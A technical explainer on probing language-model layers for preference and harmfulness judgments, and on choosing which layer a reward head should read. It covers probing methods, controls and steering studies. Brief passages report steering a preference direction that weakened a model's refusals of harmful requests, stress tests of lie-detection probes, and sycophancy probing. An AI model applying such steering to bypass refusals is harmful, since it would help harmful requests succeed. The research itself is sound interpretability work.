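# Where a language model represents preference and safety judgments, and which layer a reward model should read

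## Layers, reward models and three meanings of "where"

A large language model turns text into lists of numbers and processes them in a series of steps called layers. Researchers can read judgments from the numbers at intermediate layers, such as whether a request is harmful or which of two replies people would prefer. The location of these judgments matters for building a reward model, which gives each reply a score meant to match human preference. Developers use the scores to train chatbots and to pick the best of several candidate replies. The standard design computes the score from the last layer, which may not be the best one to use.

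### Tokens, hidden states and the residual stream

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Lambert's *Lecture 1*, from a course on training with human feedback, describes how a model produces a reply by repeatedly predicting the next token from the tokens so far.

Most current models are transformers. A transformer first looks up a vector, the embedding, for each token. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, each with two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that processes each token's vector separately. A token's hidden state at a given layer is its vector after that layer. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model has 32 layers, and each hidden state has 4,096 entries. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the latest token's hidden state into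 a score for every token in the vocabulary.

Layers do not overwrite the hidden state; they add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. Each layer "reads" from the stream by a linear projection and "writes" by adding its result back in. For a model with L layers the last hidden state is therefore

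h_final = h_embed + (attention₁ + MLP₁) + … + (attention_L + MLP_L)

What a layer adds stays in the sum until a later layer removes it. Information readable at layer 12 may well still be there at layer 30, though other layers will have added a good deal by then. Elhage and colleagues also point out that rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that interact with it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A single entry of the vector therefore need not mean anything by itself, so researchers look for directions, which are weighted sums over all the entries. A linear probe is such a weighted sum, fitted on labelled examples without changing the model.

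Models have different numbers of layers, so comparisons between them use relative depth, which is the layer's number divided by the total. Layer 16 of 32 and layer 40 of 80 both have a relative depth of 0.5.

### From next-token scores to a reward

To build a reward model, a developer takes a trained language model, removes the unembedding and puts a reward head in its place. The head consists of one weight vector w and one constant b:

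r = w·h + b

Here h is the last token's hidden state after the final layer, and w·h multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. If h has 4,096 entries, the head has 4,097 parameters, while the backbone has billions. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, put this head on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the same formula for backbones from 350 million to 70 billion parameters. The last token is the natural choice because attention only runs backwards, so no other token's hidden state can draw on the complete reply. The usual method discards the outputs at all other tokens, according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026).

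Some reward models have no separate head that could be moved to another layer. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes two such designs. Generative reward models write their judgment as text, and implicit reward models derive a reward from the probabilities a language model assigns to a reply.

The training data are pairs of replies to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, the loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model of comparisons, in which every item has a positive strength p and a judge picks item i over item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Putting p = e^r turns this into a function of the difference in scores:

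P(preferred beats rejected) = σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

loss = −ln σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

Suppose the preferred reply scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)) = 0.69, and the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37. If people had preferred the other reply, the same scores would give a probability of 0.31 and a loss of 1.17. Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would also give 0.69, since adding a constant to both scores doesn't change their difference.

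For the same reason, b cancels out of the comparison, leaving w·(h_preferred − h_rejected). Training the head therefore means finding one direction along which preferred replies lie further than rejected ones. A layer is a good place for a reward head if its hidden states contain such a direction and the direction still works on data from other sources.

Comparisons between layers depend heavily on whether training updates the backbone as well as the head. Usually it updates both, so the final hidden states can change to suit the head. If the backbone is frozen, training changes only the head, and the hidden states stay fixed.

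### Four judgments under two names

A standard source of labelled pairs is HH-RLHF, a dataset with helpful and harmless subsets that Bai, Jones and colleagues collected at the AI company Anthropic and described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). For the helpful subset, crowdworkers asked a model for help with any text-based task, saw two replies at each turn and picked the more helpful and honest one. For the harmless subset, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful of the two, so a reward model trained for harmlessness has to treat the other reply as preferred. The core dataset has 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness, about four per conversation.

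Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, so the labels are noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, and there is little reason to expect a reward model to come near 100% accuracy on this data.

The two subsets also conflict. Preference models (the paper's term for reward models) trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance on the other, probably because a flat refusal is both harmless and unhelpful. Training on a mixture of both largely fixed the problem. In a layer study, however, a direction fitted on one subset can point the wrong way on the other, and a single pooled accuracy for "preference" would hide this.

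HH-RLHF is about which reply people prefer. Papers on preference and safety also study other judgments, often in much the same words, including whether a request is harmful and whether the model refuses it. Harmfulness is a property of the request and refusal is the model's behavior, so a model can comply with a harmful request or refuse a harmless one because it contains an alarming word. Suppose a user asks for help writing a threatening letter to a former landlord, and the two candidate replies are a bare refusal and a refusal that offers to draft a firm complaint instead. People may well prefer the offer, but neither harmfulness nor refusal explains that preference, because both replies refuse the same harmful request.

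The remaining judgment is the model's own choice between tasks. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) offered models two tasks at a time and recorded which one they completed, without using human ratings. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, a probe fitted on the model's ordinary choices rated benign tasks above harmful ones. This order reversed when a prompt gave the model an evil persona, even though people's opinions of the tasks had not changed.

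The labels in the harmless subset of HH-RLHF show which of two replies to the same conversation is preferred, not whether the request is harmful. Anything the two replies' hidden states share cancels in h_preferred − h_rejected, and the harmfulness of the request is largely shared. A head trained on these pairs therefore learns to rank replies to provocative prompts. Testing whether it also recognises harmful requests requires labels for the requests themselves.

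### What a layer number can mean

When a paper reports that a model represents preference "at layer 20", the claim can mean at least three things. First, the judgment may be decodable there, meaning that a probe can predict it from that layer's hidden states. This does not show that the model uses the information. Second, layer 20 may be where the judgment affects behaviour. Establishing this takes a causal test, in which the experimenter changes the hidden states at that layer and measures whether the output changes. Third, layer 20 may be where the output head reads the judgment. In a standard reward model, the head always reads the final layer, although the information it reads there may come from any earlier layer.

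These locations can differ within a single model. In Gemma-3-27B, Gilg and colleagues found that their probe for the model's own task choices generalised best at layer 32, but adding the probe's direction to the hidden states shifted those choices most at layer 23, nine layers earlier.

For reward models the separation looks more drastic, on thinner evidence. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, uses the fact that h_final is a sum. Multiplying every term of the sum by w splits the reward into one contribution per attention part and one per MLP:

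r = w·h_embed + Σ (w·attention + w·MLP) + b

Nadaf applied this to Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available reward model. The last layer's MLP was among the ten largest contributors in 199 of 200 helpfulness pairs. Nadaf also ran a causal test on one of those pairs, swapping each part's output between the preferred and the rejected reply. Across the model's 64 parts, larger contributions were moderately associated with smaller causal effects (a rank correlation of −0.445). Swapping the first layer's MLP output moved the score by about 30 units, while swapping the outputs of the late MLPs that contributed most had almost no effect.

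The causal test is limited evidence because it used only one pair for each quality that Nadaf examined. A large effect in the first layer is also weak evidence that preference is located there, since disrupting the earliest processing disrupts everything that follows. Nadaf's explanation for the late MLPs, that parallel paths compensate for the swap, cannot apply to the last MLP because no layer comes after it. The result does show, more narrowly, that a part's share of the final sum does not predict the effect of changing that part.

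### Why the final layer is the default, and the case against it

The final layer is the obvious place for a reward head, because the model has finished its computation by then and the unembedding that the head replaces was already attached there. *Would I Lie To You?* (Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović, 2024) traces the simplest version of this design, a head applied directly to the last token's final hidden state, to the way OpenAI's first GPT handled text classification. The habit extends well beyond reward models. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (Batra, Gumber and colleagues, May 2026) still described using only the final layer, or shallow mixtures of layers, as "widespread practice".

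One argument against reading rewards from the final hidden state is that pretraining uses that state directly only to predict the next token, through the unembedding. Training therefore favours whatever separates the likely next tokens from the rest. At the end of a finished reply, the next token is almost certain, but a reward head has to judge everything that came before. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović make a related point about their own design, saying that when training starts from a model tuned only on example answers, its hidden states are "likely sub-optimal for computing rewards". They addressed this by training the backbone too, without moving the head. Because that alternative exists, the objection is strongest when the backbone is frozen.

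*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence that middle layers can offer better features. It tested every layer's hidden states as text embeddings on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, which includes classification, clustering and reranking. The models included Pythia and Llama 3, both ordinary transformers; Mamba, which has no attention; and BERT, which learns by filling in masked words. Some intermediate layer beat the last one on nearly every task. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near mid-depth. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) had already found gains of at least 2% in three smaller-scale comparisons.

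Skean and colleagues link the pattern to compression. They take the hidden states of all tokens in a prompt and use entropy to measure how evenly the variation among them is spread across different directions. Low entropy means that a few directions account for most of the variation. In Pythia, entropy dips in the middle layers, and Skean and colleagues argue that these layers have discarded noise while keeping the content that matters.

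Their comparison with image models bears more directly on the case against the final layer. Four of the five image models they tested kept improving up to the last layer. The exception, AIM, was the only one trained to predict the next piece of an image from the previous ones, and its accuracy peaked in the middle layers. This fits the idea that next-token training makes the last layers less useful. BERT fits less well because it shows little of the mid-depth compression, yet the paper reports the middle-layer advantage for all the language architectures it tested.

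In slides for a July 2025 talk, also titled *Layer by Layer*, Skean (2025) advised practitioners to test layers between 20% and 70% of depth, or roughly layers 6 to 22 in a 32-layer model. That is sensible advice for a search, but the published gains may slightly overstate the method's benefit. They compare the best of many layers with one fixed layer, and someone who has to pick a layer before seeing the test results will not always pick the best. The tasks are also quite different from reward modelling. Sorting texts by topic or similarity does not require judging which of two fluent replies to the same prompt is better, and the embeddings came from models not trained to score replies.

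For reward models, the more specific question is whether a direction fitted on middle-layer hidden states ranks replies from new datasets better than one fitted on final-layer hidden states, and whether any advantage remains when training can also change the backbone.

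## How to probe every layer for a judgment

Running a text once through a frozen model produces hidden states at every layer, so a researcher can save them all and fit a separate linear probe to each layer. Fitting the probes takes little compute. Choosing examples that isolate the judgment is harder, as is making sure that a difference between two layers isn't due to chance.

### Pairs that differ in little else

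A probe picks up whatever separates the two classes in its training data, so the examples should differ in the judgment of interest and in as little else as possible. For human preference, HH-RLHF already has suitable pairs. For harmfulness, a common source of contrasting requests is XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that uses the same alarming words in both classes. For example, "kill" appears in a safe prompt about killing a Python process and in an unsafe one about killing a person.

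Even matched pairs can contain a cue that lets a probe predict the label without detecting the judgment. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes for sycophancy, which they defined as agreeing with a user's false claim. A probe could have done well just by detecting agreement, so 29% of their non-sycophantic examples were replies that agreed with a user who was right.

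### Which token to read

To study how a model judges a request, researchers often read the hidden state at the last prompt token, which can draw on the whole request but not on any reply. Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so this hidden state is identical for any two replies to the same prompt. A preference probe therefore has to read hidden states from the replies to compare them.

Within a reply, a good default position to probe is the end-of-turn token, the special token that chat formats place after each message. Because the same token follows both replies, any difference between its two hidden states must come from the text before it. In chat-formatted data, it is also usually the last token, where a reward head reads, or close to it. Gilg and colleagues compared several positions for probing Gemma-3-27B's own task choices. Three positions around the end of the user's turn gave almost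 the same accuracy, while the mean over the task's tokens did visibly worse.

The mean over the reply's tokens is still worth trying, since some judgments may appear mid-text and fade by the end. For a linear probe, averaging the hidden states gives the same result as averaging the token scores. Bajwa and Poesio compared using the last token, the mean and a learned weighted average in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and found that the best choice depended on the behaviour and the data.

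Bajwa and Poesio also had to decide which tokens to leave out. In one of their datasets, formatting tokens made up 53% of a training example and were the same in both classes, so they only diluted the average. In another, the system prompt told the model to be honest or deceptive. A probe could have learned the label from that instruction, so they used only the reply's tokens.

### Differences between replies

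For each pair, the researcher subtracts the rejected reply's hidden state from the preferred one's:

d = h_preferred − h_rejected

In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) probed each layer separately, using the difference d between the activations at the final token of the preferred reply and those at the final token of the rejected reply. They entered every pair twice, as d with label 1 and as −d with label 0, because if every example were preferred minus rejected, a classifier could reach 100% accuracy by always answering 1.

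A logistic probe without a constant term has the loss −ln σ(w·d) on each copy. This is the Bradley-Terry loss, so the probe is equivalent to a reward head trained on a frozen backbone, and the researcher can put it at any layer. The two copies are a single observation, so they belong in the same split, and 500 pairs count as 500 examples when calculating the margin of error.

In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed a model two texts and completed the verdict once as "1" and once as "2". Before taking the difference between the two hidden states, they subtracted the average for all "1" completions from one and the average for all "2" completions from the other. This removed the difference between the tokens "1" and "2", and it works because either choice can be the better text. If the two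 groups were preferred and rejected replies, subtracting each group's average would remove the average difference between them, which is a large part of what the probe is meant to detect.

### Scaling and regularisation

Probing studies often have far more dimensions than examples. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) fitted harmfulness probes to 450 prompts, with hidden states of 3,584 entries in one model and 4,096 in the other. Matching 450 labels with 3,584 weights is like solving 450 equations with 3,584 unknowns. There are generally infinitely many perfect solutions for any set of labels, even random ones, so accuracy on the training data is no evidence of what the layer represents. Many of these solutions will fail on new prompts.

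Regularisation chooses among them by adding a penalty for large weights. With the usual L2 penalty, the fit minimises

average loss + λ(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d²)

where d is now the number of entries and a larger λ keeps the weights smaller. (The popular scikit-learn library sets the strength through C, which works the other way round.)

The penalty depends on the units of each entry. Suppose one entry has a standard deviation of 50 and another of 0.5. The first needs a weight of 0.02 to move the score by 1 per standard deviation, and the second needs a weight of 2. The squared weights are 0.0004 and 4, so the penalty for the second entry is 10,000 times as large for the same effect. Without scaling, the probe would rely on the large entries whether or not they were informative. Tsatsos (2026) points out in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that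 hidden states contain a few entries with very large values.

Standardising fixes this by subtracting each entry's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Balani and Panda report that without it, regularisation behaved erratically across layers, which could easily make the wrong layer look best. The researcher should compute the means and standard deviations from the training examples alone, then apply them unchanged to the rest. With difference vectors, the researcher should add the mirrored copies before standardising, so that every entry has a mean of exactly zero and standardising only rescales it.

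Having a penalty may matter more than its exact strength. In Gilg and colleagues' data, the validation correlation stayed between 0.862 and 0.870 as the strength varied roughly twentyfold.

### Choosing the layer without using the test set

The simplest design splits the data into a training set for fitting a probe at each layer, a validation set for choosing the penalty λ and the layer, and a test set for computing the figure to report. Gilg and colleagues divided 6,000 tasks into 4,000 for fitting, 1,000 for choosing the penalty and 1,000 for testing.

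Smaller datasets need nested cross-validation. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) used it with only 444 programming tasks. The probe read the last prompt token and predicted whether the code the model was about to write would pass its tests. Di Cicco set aside a random fifth of the tasks, chose the layer and penalty by cross-validation on the rest, refitted the probe, and scored it once on the held-out fifth. Over 50 such splits, the average AUC was 0.881. AUC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

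Examples that share wording should stay in the same split. Tsatsos grouped each type of safe XSTest prompt with its unsafe counterpart and always tested on a group absent from training. Likewise, all the HH-RLHF comparisons from one conversation should go into one split.

None of this helps if the validation data contain the same shortcut as the training data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), two lie-detection probes were placed at layers 4 and 5 of Llama 3.3 70B based on validation results, then performed weakly or near chance on most evaluations. Validation can find the best layer for data like the validation split, but a probe at that layer may be detecting something other than lies.

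### What each control rules out

In a **shuffled-label control**, the researcher refits the probe on scrambled training labels. For preference pairs, this means randomly flipping which reply counts as preferred. The control guards against mistaking a leak between the splits or a bug in the code for a signal. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes for a three-way classification reached 69% to 91% on 13 models and fell to 33% with shuffled labels.

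A few shuffles are enough to catch a bug but not to support a strong statistical claim. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) notes that 20 shuffles cannot give a p-value below 1/21, or about 0.048. Running a thousand can take little compute with ridge regression, which fits the labels by squared error. Its predictions are a fixed matrix times the labels, so the slow computation happens only once per layer and split. *Excess Separability* (2026) puts the time for the shuffling stage at seconds on a laptop. Logistic regression has to be refit for every shuffle.

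A probe that appears to detect a text's quality may only be detecting its length. Di Cicco found that prompt length alone predicted, with an AUC of 0.657, whether the code would pass. When Di Cicco used linear regression to predict every hidden-state entry from prompt length and subtracted the predictions, the probe's AUC fell only from 0.881 to 0.842. The same check is important for preference pairs, because taking differences removes the shared prompt but leaves any difference in length between the replies.

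A bag-of-words classifier uses the words of a text and ignores their order. If it matches the probe, the probe's result gives no reason to think the model's layers encode anything beyond vocabulary. On XSTest, the best of Tsatsos's text-only classifiers, which counted short sequences of characters, reached an AUC of 0.728, compared with 0.878 to 0.931 for the probes.

*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) shows why shuffled labels are no substitute for this comparison. It reports these accuracies for sorting texts into ten emotions:

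| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Word counts | 54.6% |
| Probe on the embedding layer | 54.5% |
| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6% |

The layer-11 probe seems to gain 53 points when compared with shuffled labels, but it gains 9 when compared with word counts. A probe on the embedding layer, which comes before any processing of context, does no better than counting words.

**A separate text encoder.** Word counts miss meaning, so a stronger control fits the same kind of probe to vectors from a separate model built to represent what texts are about. This guards against mistaking general information about content for the studied model's own evaluation. Gilg and colleagues used Qwen3-Embedding-8B as the encoder. Their probes on the chat models' hidden states outperformed it, by a wider margin on topics missing from the training data. Gemma's ranking of harmful and benign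 tasks also reversed under the evil persona, while the encoder's did not. An encoder may also partly represent quality, so a small advantage over it is hard to interpret. For someone building a reward model, a tie would mean that a separate encoder could do the same job.

**Hard negatives** are harmless examples that share the surface wording of harmful ones. They test whether the probe detects harm or just the vocabulary and style that usually accompany it. Balani and Panda compared XSTest with an easier contrast, in which harmful requests came from one dataset and ordinary instructions from another. Length alone separated the classes with an AUC of 0.688 in the easier contrast, but only 0.534 on XSTest.

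The probes scored almost perfectly on both in English, but the best layer moved from 13 to 23 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 3 to 20 of 32 in Aya-Expanse-8B. Balani and Panda interpret this as evidence that real harmfulness needs more computation than a surface cue. That is plausible, but scores of 1.000 and 0.997 make it hard to tell layers apart. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) found that the AUC in its easiest setting was close to 1 at every depth of GPT-2 and BERT. In a harder setting, the best layer was often the first or second, which is consistent with a signal carried by individual words. A peak that early is a good reason to check whether the probe relies on a vocabulary shortcut.

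### The error from picking the best layer

Suppose a model has 32 layers, a preference probe has a true accuracy of 65% at every one of them, and the researcher tests all 32 on 500 pairs. The standard error of each measured accuracy is

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 500) = 0.021

or 2.1 percentage points. If the layers' errors were independent, the highest of the 32 scores would on average lie about 2.07 standard errors above the truth, at 65 + 2.07 × 2.13 = 69.4%. The researcher would report a best layer at about 69%, some four points above the expected score of the last layer, when all the layers are equally good.

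Neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream and tend to get the same pairs wrong, so their errors are not independent. If the errors of any two layers had a correlation of 0.8, the expected inflation would be √(1 − 0.8) ≈ 0.45 times what it is for independent layers, or about two points.

The inflation measured in language models is often smaller still. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) compared the peak accuracy over twelve layers with the accuracy of a layer chosen on other data, and found average gaps of 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) used nested cross-validation and estimated the bias at 0.010 or less. Inflation of this size hardly affects a ten-point gain, but it matters for the gains of around two points at the lower end of the middle-layer results.

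In models of brain recordings, *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) found that choosing the layer on test data inflated the peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 at worst. In 9 of 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer seemed to beat the output, but did clearly worse than the output when the layer was chosen on validation data. Eleven intermediate peaks survived this check, but the largest also appeared in a copy of the model with random weights, so training had not produced it. These numbers may not carry over to language models, but the same false finding is a concern when comparing reward heads.

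Choosing the layer on separate data removes this bias. A researcher who has to choose and score the layer on the same data can correct for the search by shuffling the labels, refitting the probe at every layer, and recording the highest score. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of highest scores that the real peak has to beat. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026) explains that each shuffle must be the same at every layer, because independent shuffles would destroy the correlation between neighbouring layers that the test has to account for.

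Such a test can show that some layer beats chance. Comparing two layers on the same test pairs can show whether one beats the other. Only the pairs that one layer gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in accuracy. If 50 of 500 pairs are like this, the standard error of the difference is about √50 / 500, or 1.4 percentage points, so a one-point lead is no evidence that a layer is better.

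### Reporting a plateau

Accuracy often rises through the early layers and then stays nearly level. In their sweep of Gemma-3-27B, Gilg and colleagues described a broad plateau from layer 26 to layer 35. That range is more informative than the exact peak, which was at layer 32 when they read the end-of-turn token and at layer 29 when they read the token naming the next speaker.

The best layer can change with how the data are split. In Di Cicco's study, layer 30 scored best most often, but in only 16 of 50 splits, and layer 29 scored best in 13. Cross-validated AUC ranged only from 0.873 to 0.878 across the eight layers tested. The sweep covered only layers 29 to 36 of 36, so it cannot show whether an earlier layer would have done as well. For Tsatsos's probes on Llama-3.1-8B, the chosen layer varied between 12 and 23 depending on which prompts were held out.

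A good report therefore plots the score for every layer, including the last, with its uncertainty. It also gives the range of layers that the test data cannot distinguish from the best one, and how often each layer scored highest. "Accuracy is level from layer 14 to layer 22 of 32 and three points lower at the last layer" is usually a more useful finding than "Layer 17 is best". If later experiments need a single layer, the researcher can decide in advance how to choose it. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), for example, breaks exact ties by choosing the earlier layer.

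For a reward model, the most important question is whether the plateau includes the last layer. Maiya and colleagues found that their supervised probes levelled off 40% to 50% of the way through the layers and stayed level to the end. Such a result shows that preference is readable from mid-depth onwards, but it gives no reason to move the reward head off the last layer, at least for data like the training set.

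Researchers who report layer numbers should say how they count them, because some papers number the first layer 0 and others number it 1. Tsatsos also found that the standard code for Llama and Qwen applies a final normalisation step to the last saved hidden state but not to the earlier ones. Researchers comparing middle and final layers should therefore say whether they took the final state before or after that step.

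### Why the probe should stay simple

A small neural network may read a judgment more accurately than a weighted sum can, which may be reason enough to use one in a detector. But its success is weaker evidence of where the model represents the judgment, because the network can compute the judgment itself from simpler features. As an extreme example, layers 6 through 30 of the model compute everything represented at layer 30 from the hidden states of all tokens at layer 5. If we counted those layers as a probe, we would have to conclude that all of it was already represented at layer 5. A weighted sum can compute much less, so when it succeeds, the model has probably done most of the computation by the layer being probed.

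Control tasks, a method from Hewitt and Liang, measure how much a probe can learn by itself rather than read from the layer. In a study of individual words, each word gets an arbitrary but fixed label, which a probe can predict only by memorising words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) subtracts the score on such a task from the score on the real one and calls the difference selectivity. Scores of 90% on the real task and 85% on the arbitrary one mostly show that the probe can memorise. Whole replies seldom appear in both training and test data, so a probe is less likely to succeed by memorising them, but a flexible probe can still do computation that the researcher then credits to the layer.

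A simpler probe, which needs no fitting, provides a check on logistic regression. Its direction is the mean hidden state of one class minus the mean of the other. If both probes plateau at the same layers, the location of the plateau is less likely to be a product of the fitting method.

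## Where preferences can be read and where they affect choices

Gilg and colleagues conducted the most complete study of preferences in ordinary language models, as opposed to reward models. They read a model's own choices between tasks, then changed them by editing its hidden states. Most work on which reply people prefer reads the preference without trying to change the model's choices.

### A direction fitted to the model's own choices

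The tasks in the study came from five public sources, including real ChatGPT requests, competition mathematics and requests for harmful help. From the choices that Gemma-3-27B and the larger Qwen-3.5-122B made between pairs of tasks, Gilg and colleagues estimated a utility for each task. They assumed that a task's value fluctuates around its utility μ from one comparison to the next, and that the model picks whichever task has the higher value at that moment. With normally distributed fluctuations, this gives

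P(task i beats task j) = Φ((μ_i − μ_j) / √(σ_i² + σ_j²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, and σ is the size of a task's fluctuations. If σ² is 0.5 for both tasks, a utility gap of 1 means that the model picks the better-liked task 84% of the time.

Gilg and colleagues then showed the model each task by itself and trained a ridge regression probe to predict the task's utility from the hidden state at the end-of-turn token. On new tasks, predicted and measured utilities correlated at 0.867 in Gemma and 0.943 in Qwen. When they left each topic out of training in turn and tested on it, the correlations were 0.834 and 0.872. Both probes beat the text-encoder baseline.

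A probe could still score well by detecting some fixed property of the tasks that correlates with the model's choices. To check, Gilg and colleagues kept the tasks the same and changed the preferences. In one test, they edited one sentence of a ten-sentence biography in the prompt so that the character either loved or hated a subject. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma, the task matching that subject had the largest change in probe score among the 50 tasks.

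For the evil-persona test, Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic and gave each request a prewritten reply that complied. In Gemma, the probe scored the harmful conversations an average of 4.52 points lower than the harmless ones by default, but 1.15 points higher with the persona. With the text encoder, the harmful conversations still scored lower under the persona, but the gap shrank from 3.23 points to 1.01.

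This reversal appeared cleanly only in Gemma, and only at the end of the ready-made reply. At the end of the user's request, the gap narrowed in both models without changing sign. The encoder's scores also reversed in a different test, on true and false statements, when the prompt instructed the model to lie. A reversal alone is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found an internal evaluation.

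The predictions for whole sets of tasks are more convincing. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with Gemma's default utilities, yet the probe fitted on default choices predicted them with a correlation of +0.243. A probe that recovered only the default preferences should have had a negative correlation. Still, 0.243 is low, and the result may not extend to characters created through training. When Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen into a sadist, the default probe's correlation with the new utilities was −0.10.

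### Agreement between layers

Gemma has 62 layers, and a probe at layer 2 already reached a correlation of about 0.6. Accuracy then rose smoothly to the plateau at layers 26 to 35 and declined slowly up to layer 59, the last one tested. No single layer stands out as the place where the preference appears.

The direction of the preference probes changes with depth. Gilg and colleagues compared the probes' weight vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Probes from layers 29 to 59 had similarities of at least 0.5 with one another, and at least 0.8 between neighbours. Probes from layers 2 to 17 were nearly perpendicular to them. From about layer 26 on, a probe fitted at one layer also made good predictions from the hidden states of another, but early probes failed on late layers. Reading preferences from almost any of this model's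 later layers therefore gives similar results.

Layer 32 contains other directions that predict the choices. Gilg and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the hidden states, fitted a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process. Accuracy on new tasks from familiar topics barely fell, but accuracy on unfamiliar topics collapsed after the first removal. In a layer sweep, high accuracy on familiar material may therefore come from many topic-specific cues, which will be of little use on a new dataset.

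### The best layer to read and the best layer to change

Gilg and colleagues tested whether the direction affects choices by steering Gemma. They showed it two tasks, added the direction to the hidden states of one task's tokens and subtracted it from the other's. At layer 23, with a change of only 6% of the hidden states' average length, Gemma picked a task about 99% of the time when they added the direction and about 1% of the time when they subtracted it. A random direction of the same size had no effect. Adding the direction to all tokens at layer 25 also weakened refusals, raising compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%.

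Steering worked mainly at layers 17 to 26, with a peak at layer 23, and had almost no effect above layer 35. The probe generalised best at layer 32, so a researcher who steered there would have been six layers past the effective range. Reading preferences at layer 23 would have been a much smaller mistake, because the probe there also predicted utilities well, with a correlation of 0.874 in one evaluation.

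Part of the gap may come from the choice of tokens. The probe read the end-of-turn token, but the steering changed the task tokens. Later tokens can pick up such a change only through attention in the remaining layers. If Gemma has already passed the relevant information to later tokens by layer 35, editing the task tokens after that is too late.

Gilg and colleagues found evidence for this sequence using activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. They ran each pair of tasks in both orders and copied the end-of-turn hidden state from one run into the other. Copying it at a single layer up to layer 24 almost never flipped the model's choice. At layers 28 to 34, copying it flipped more than half of the choices, and at layer 35 the effect was nearly gone.

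At the end-of-turn token, the layers where a change affects the model's choice lie within the plateau where the probe reads preferences best. This suggests that the gap between layers 23 and 32 reflects the movement of information between tokens more than a general rule that models use preferences before researchers can read them. Probing and steering the same tokens at every layer would test this directly.

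The patching result also needs careful interpretation because the copied state contained more than a preference. When Gilg and colleagues replaced both tasks in the receiving prompt with unrelated ones, patching all layers still flipped 31% of choices, compared with about 84% for the original tasks. Some of the copied information evidently meant "choose the second task", whatever that task was. The probe had read prompts with only one task, so there was no second task to choose.

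After layer 35, a probe on the end-of-turn token's hidden state still predicts utilities well, but replacing that hidden state no longer changes the model's choice. Probe accuracy alone would not reveal this loss of effect.

Steering shows that the direction can change Gemma's choices, but Gemma can make nearly all the same choices without it. When Gilg and colleagues removed the direction from every token, choices stayed the same in 98% to 99% of pairs, even at layer 23. Removing a random direction changed more choices, leaving 75% to 97% the same. They suggest that choices depend on many other directions, some of which a random removal disrupts. This explanation is doubtful because the hidden states have 5,376 entries, so a random direction should overlap very little with any particular direction. The control may be flawed, but that would not change the result of removing the original direction.

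The probe was more accurate in Qwen than in Gemma, but steering barely worked. At layer 38 of 48, the correlation was 0.946, but steering moved the probability of choosing a task by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. Gilg and colleagues tried six layers and much larger changes without success. They used only ten pairs, but an effect as large as Gemma's would still have been obvious. Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the small networks in a layer. This may weaken steering at a single layer.

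### Layer sweeps on labelled replies

The labels relevant to a reward model mark which of two replies is better, and nearly all the evidence about layers comes from probes. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) fitted probes on up to 500 labelled pairs and used them to label 50,000 more for training. In Qwen3-0.6B, probe accuracy rose steeply through the early layers and peaked near layer 15 of 28 before levelling off or falling slightly. When there is no validation data, they recommend reading between half and two-thirds of the way through a model.

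That peak comes from Nectar, a dataset that OpenAI's GPT-4 ranked. GPT-4 also supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback, another popular source of pairs. Of the three standard datasets in the study, only HH-RLHF contains human choices. The probes' accuracies on the pretrained models were:

| Model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | Nectar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 57.7% | 62.1% | 75.3% |
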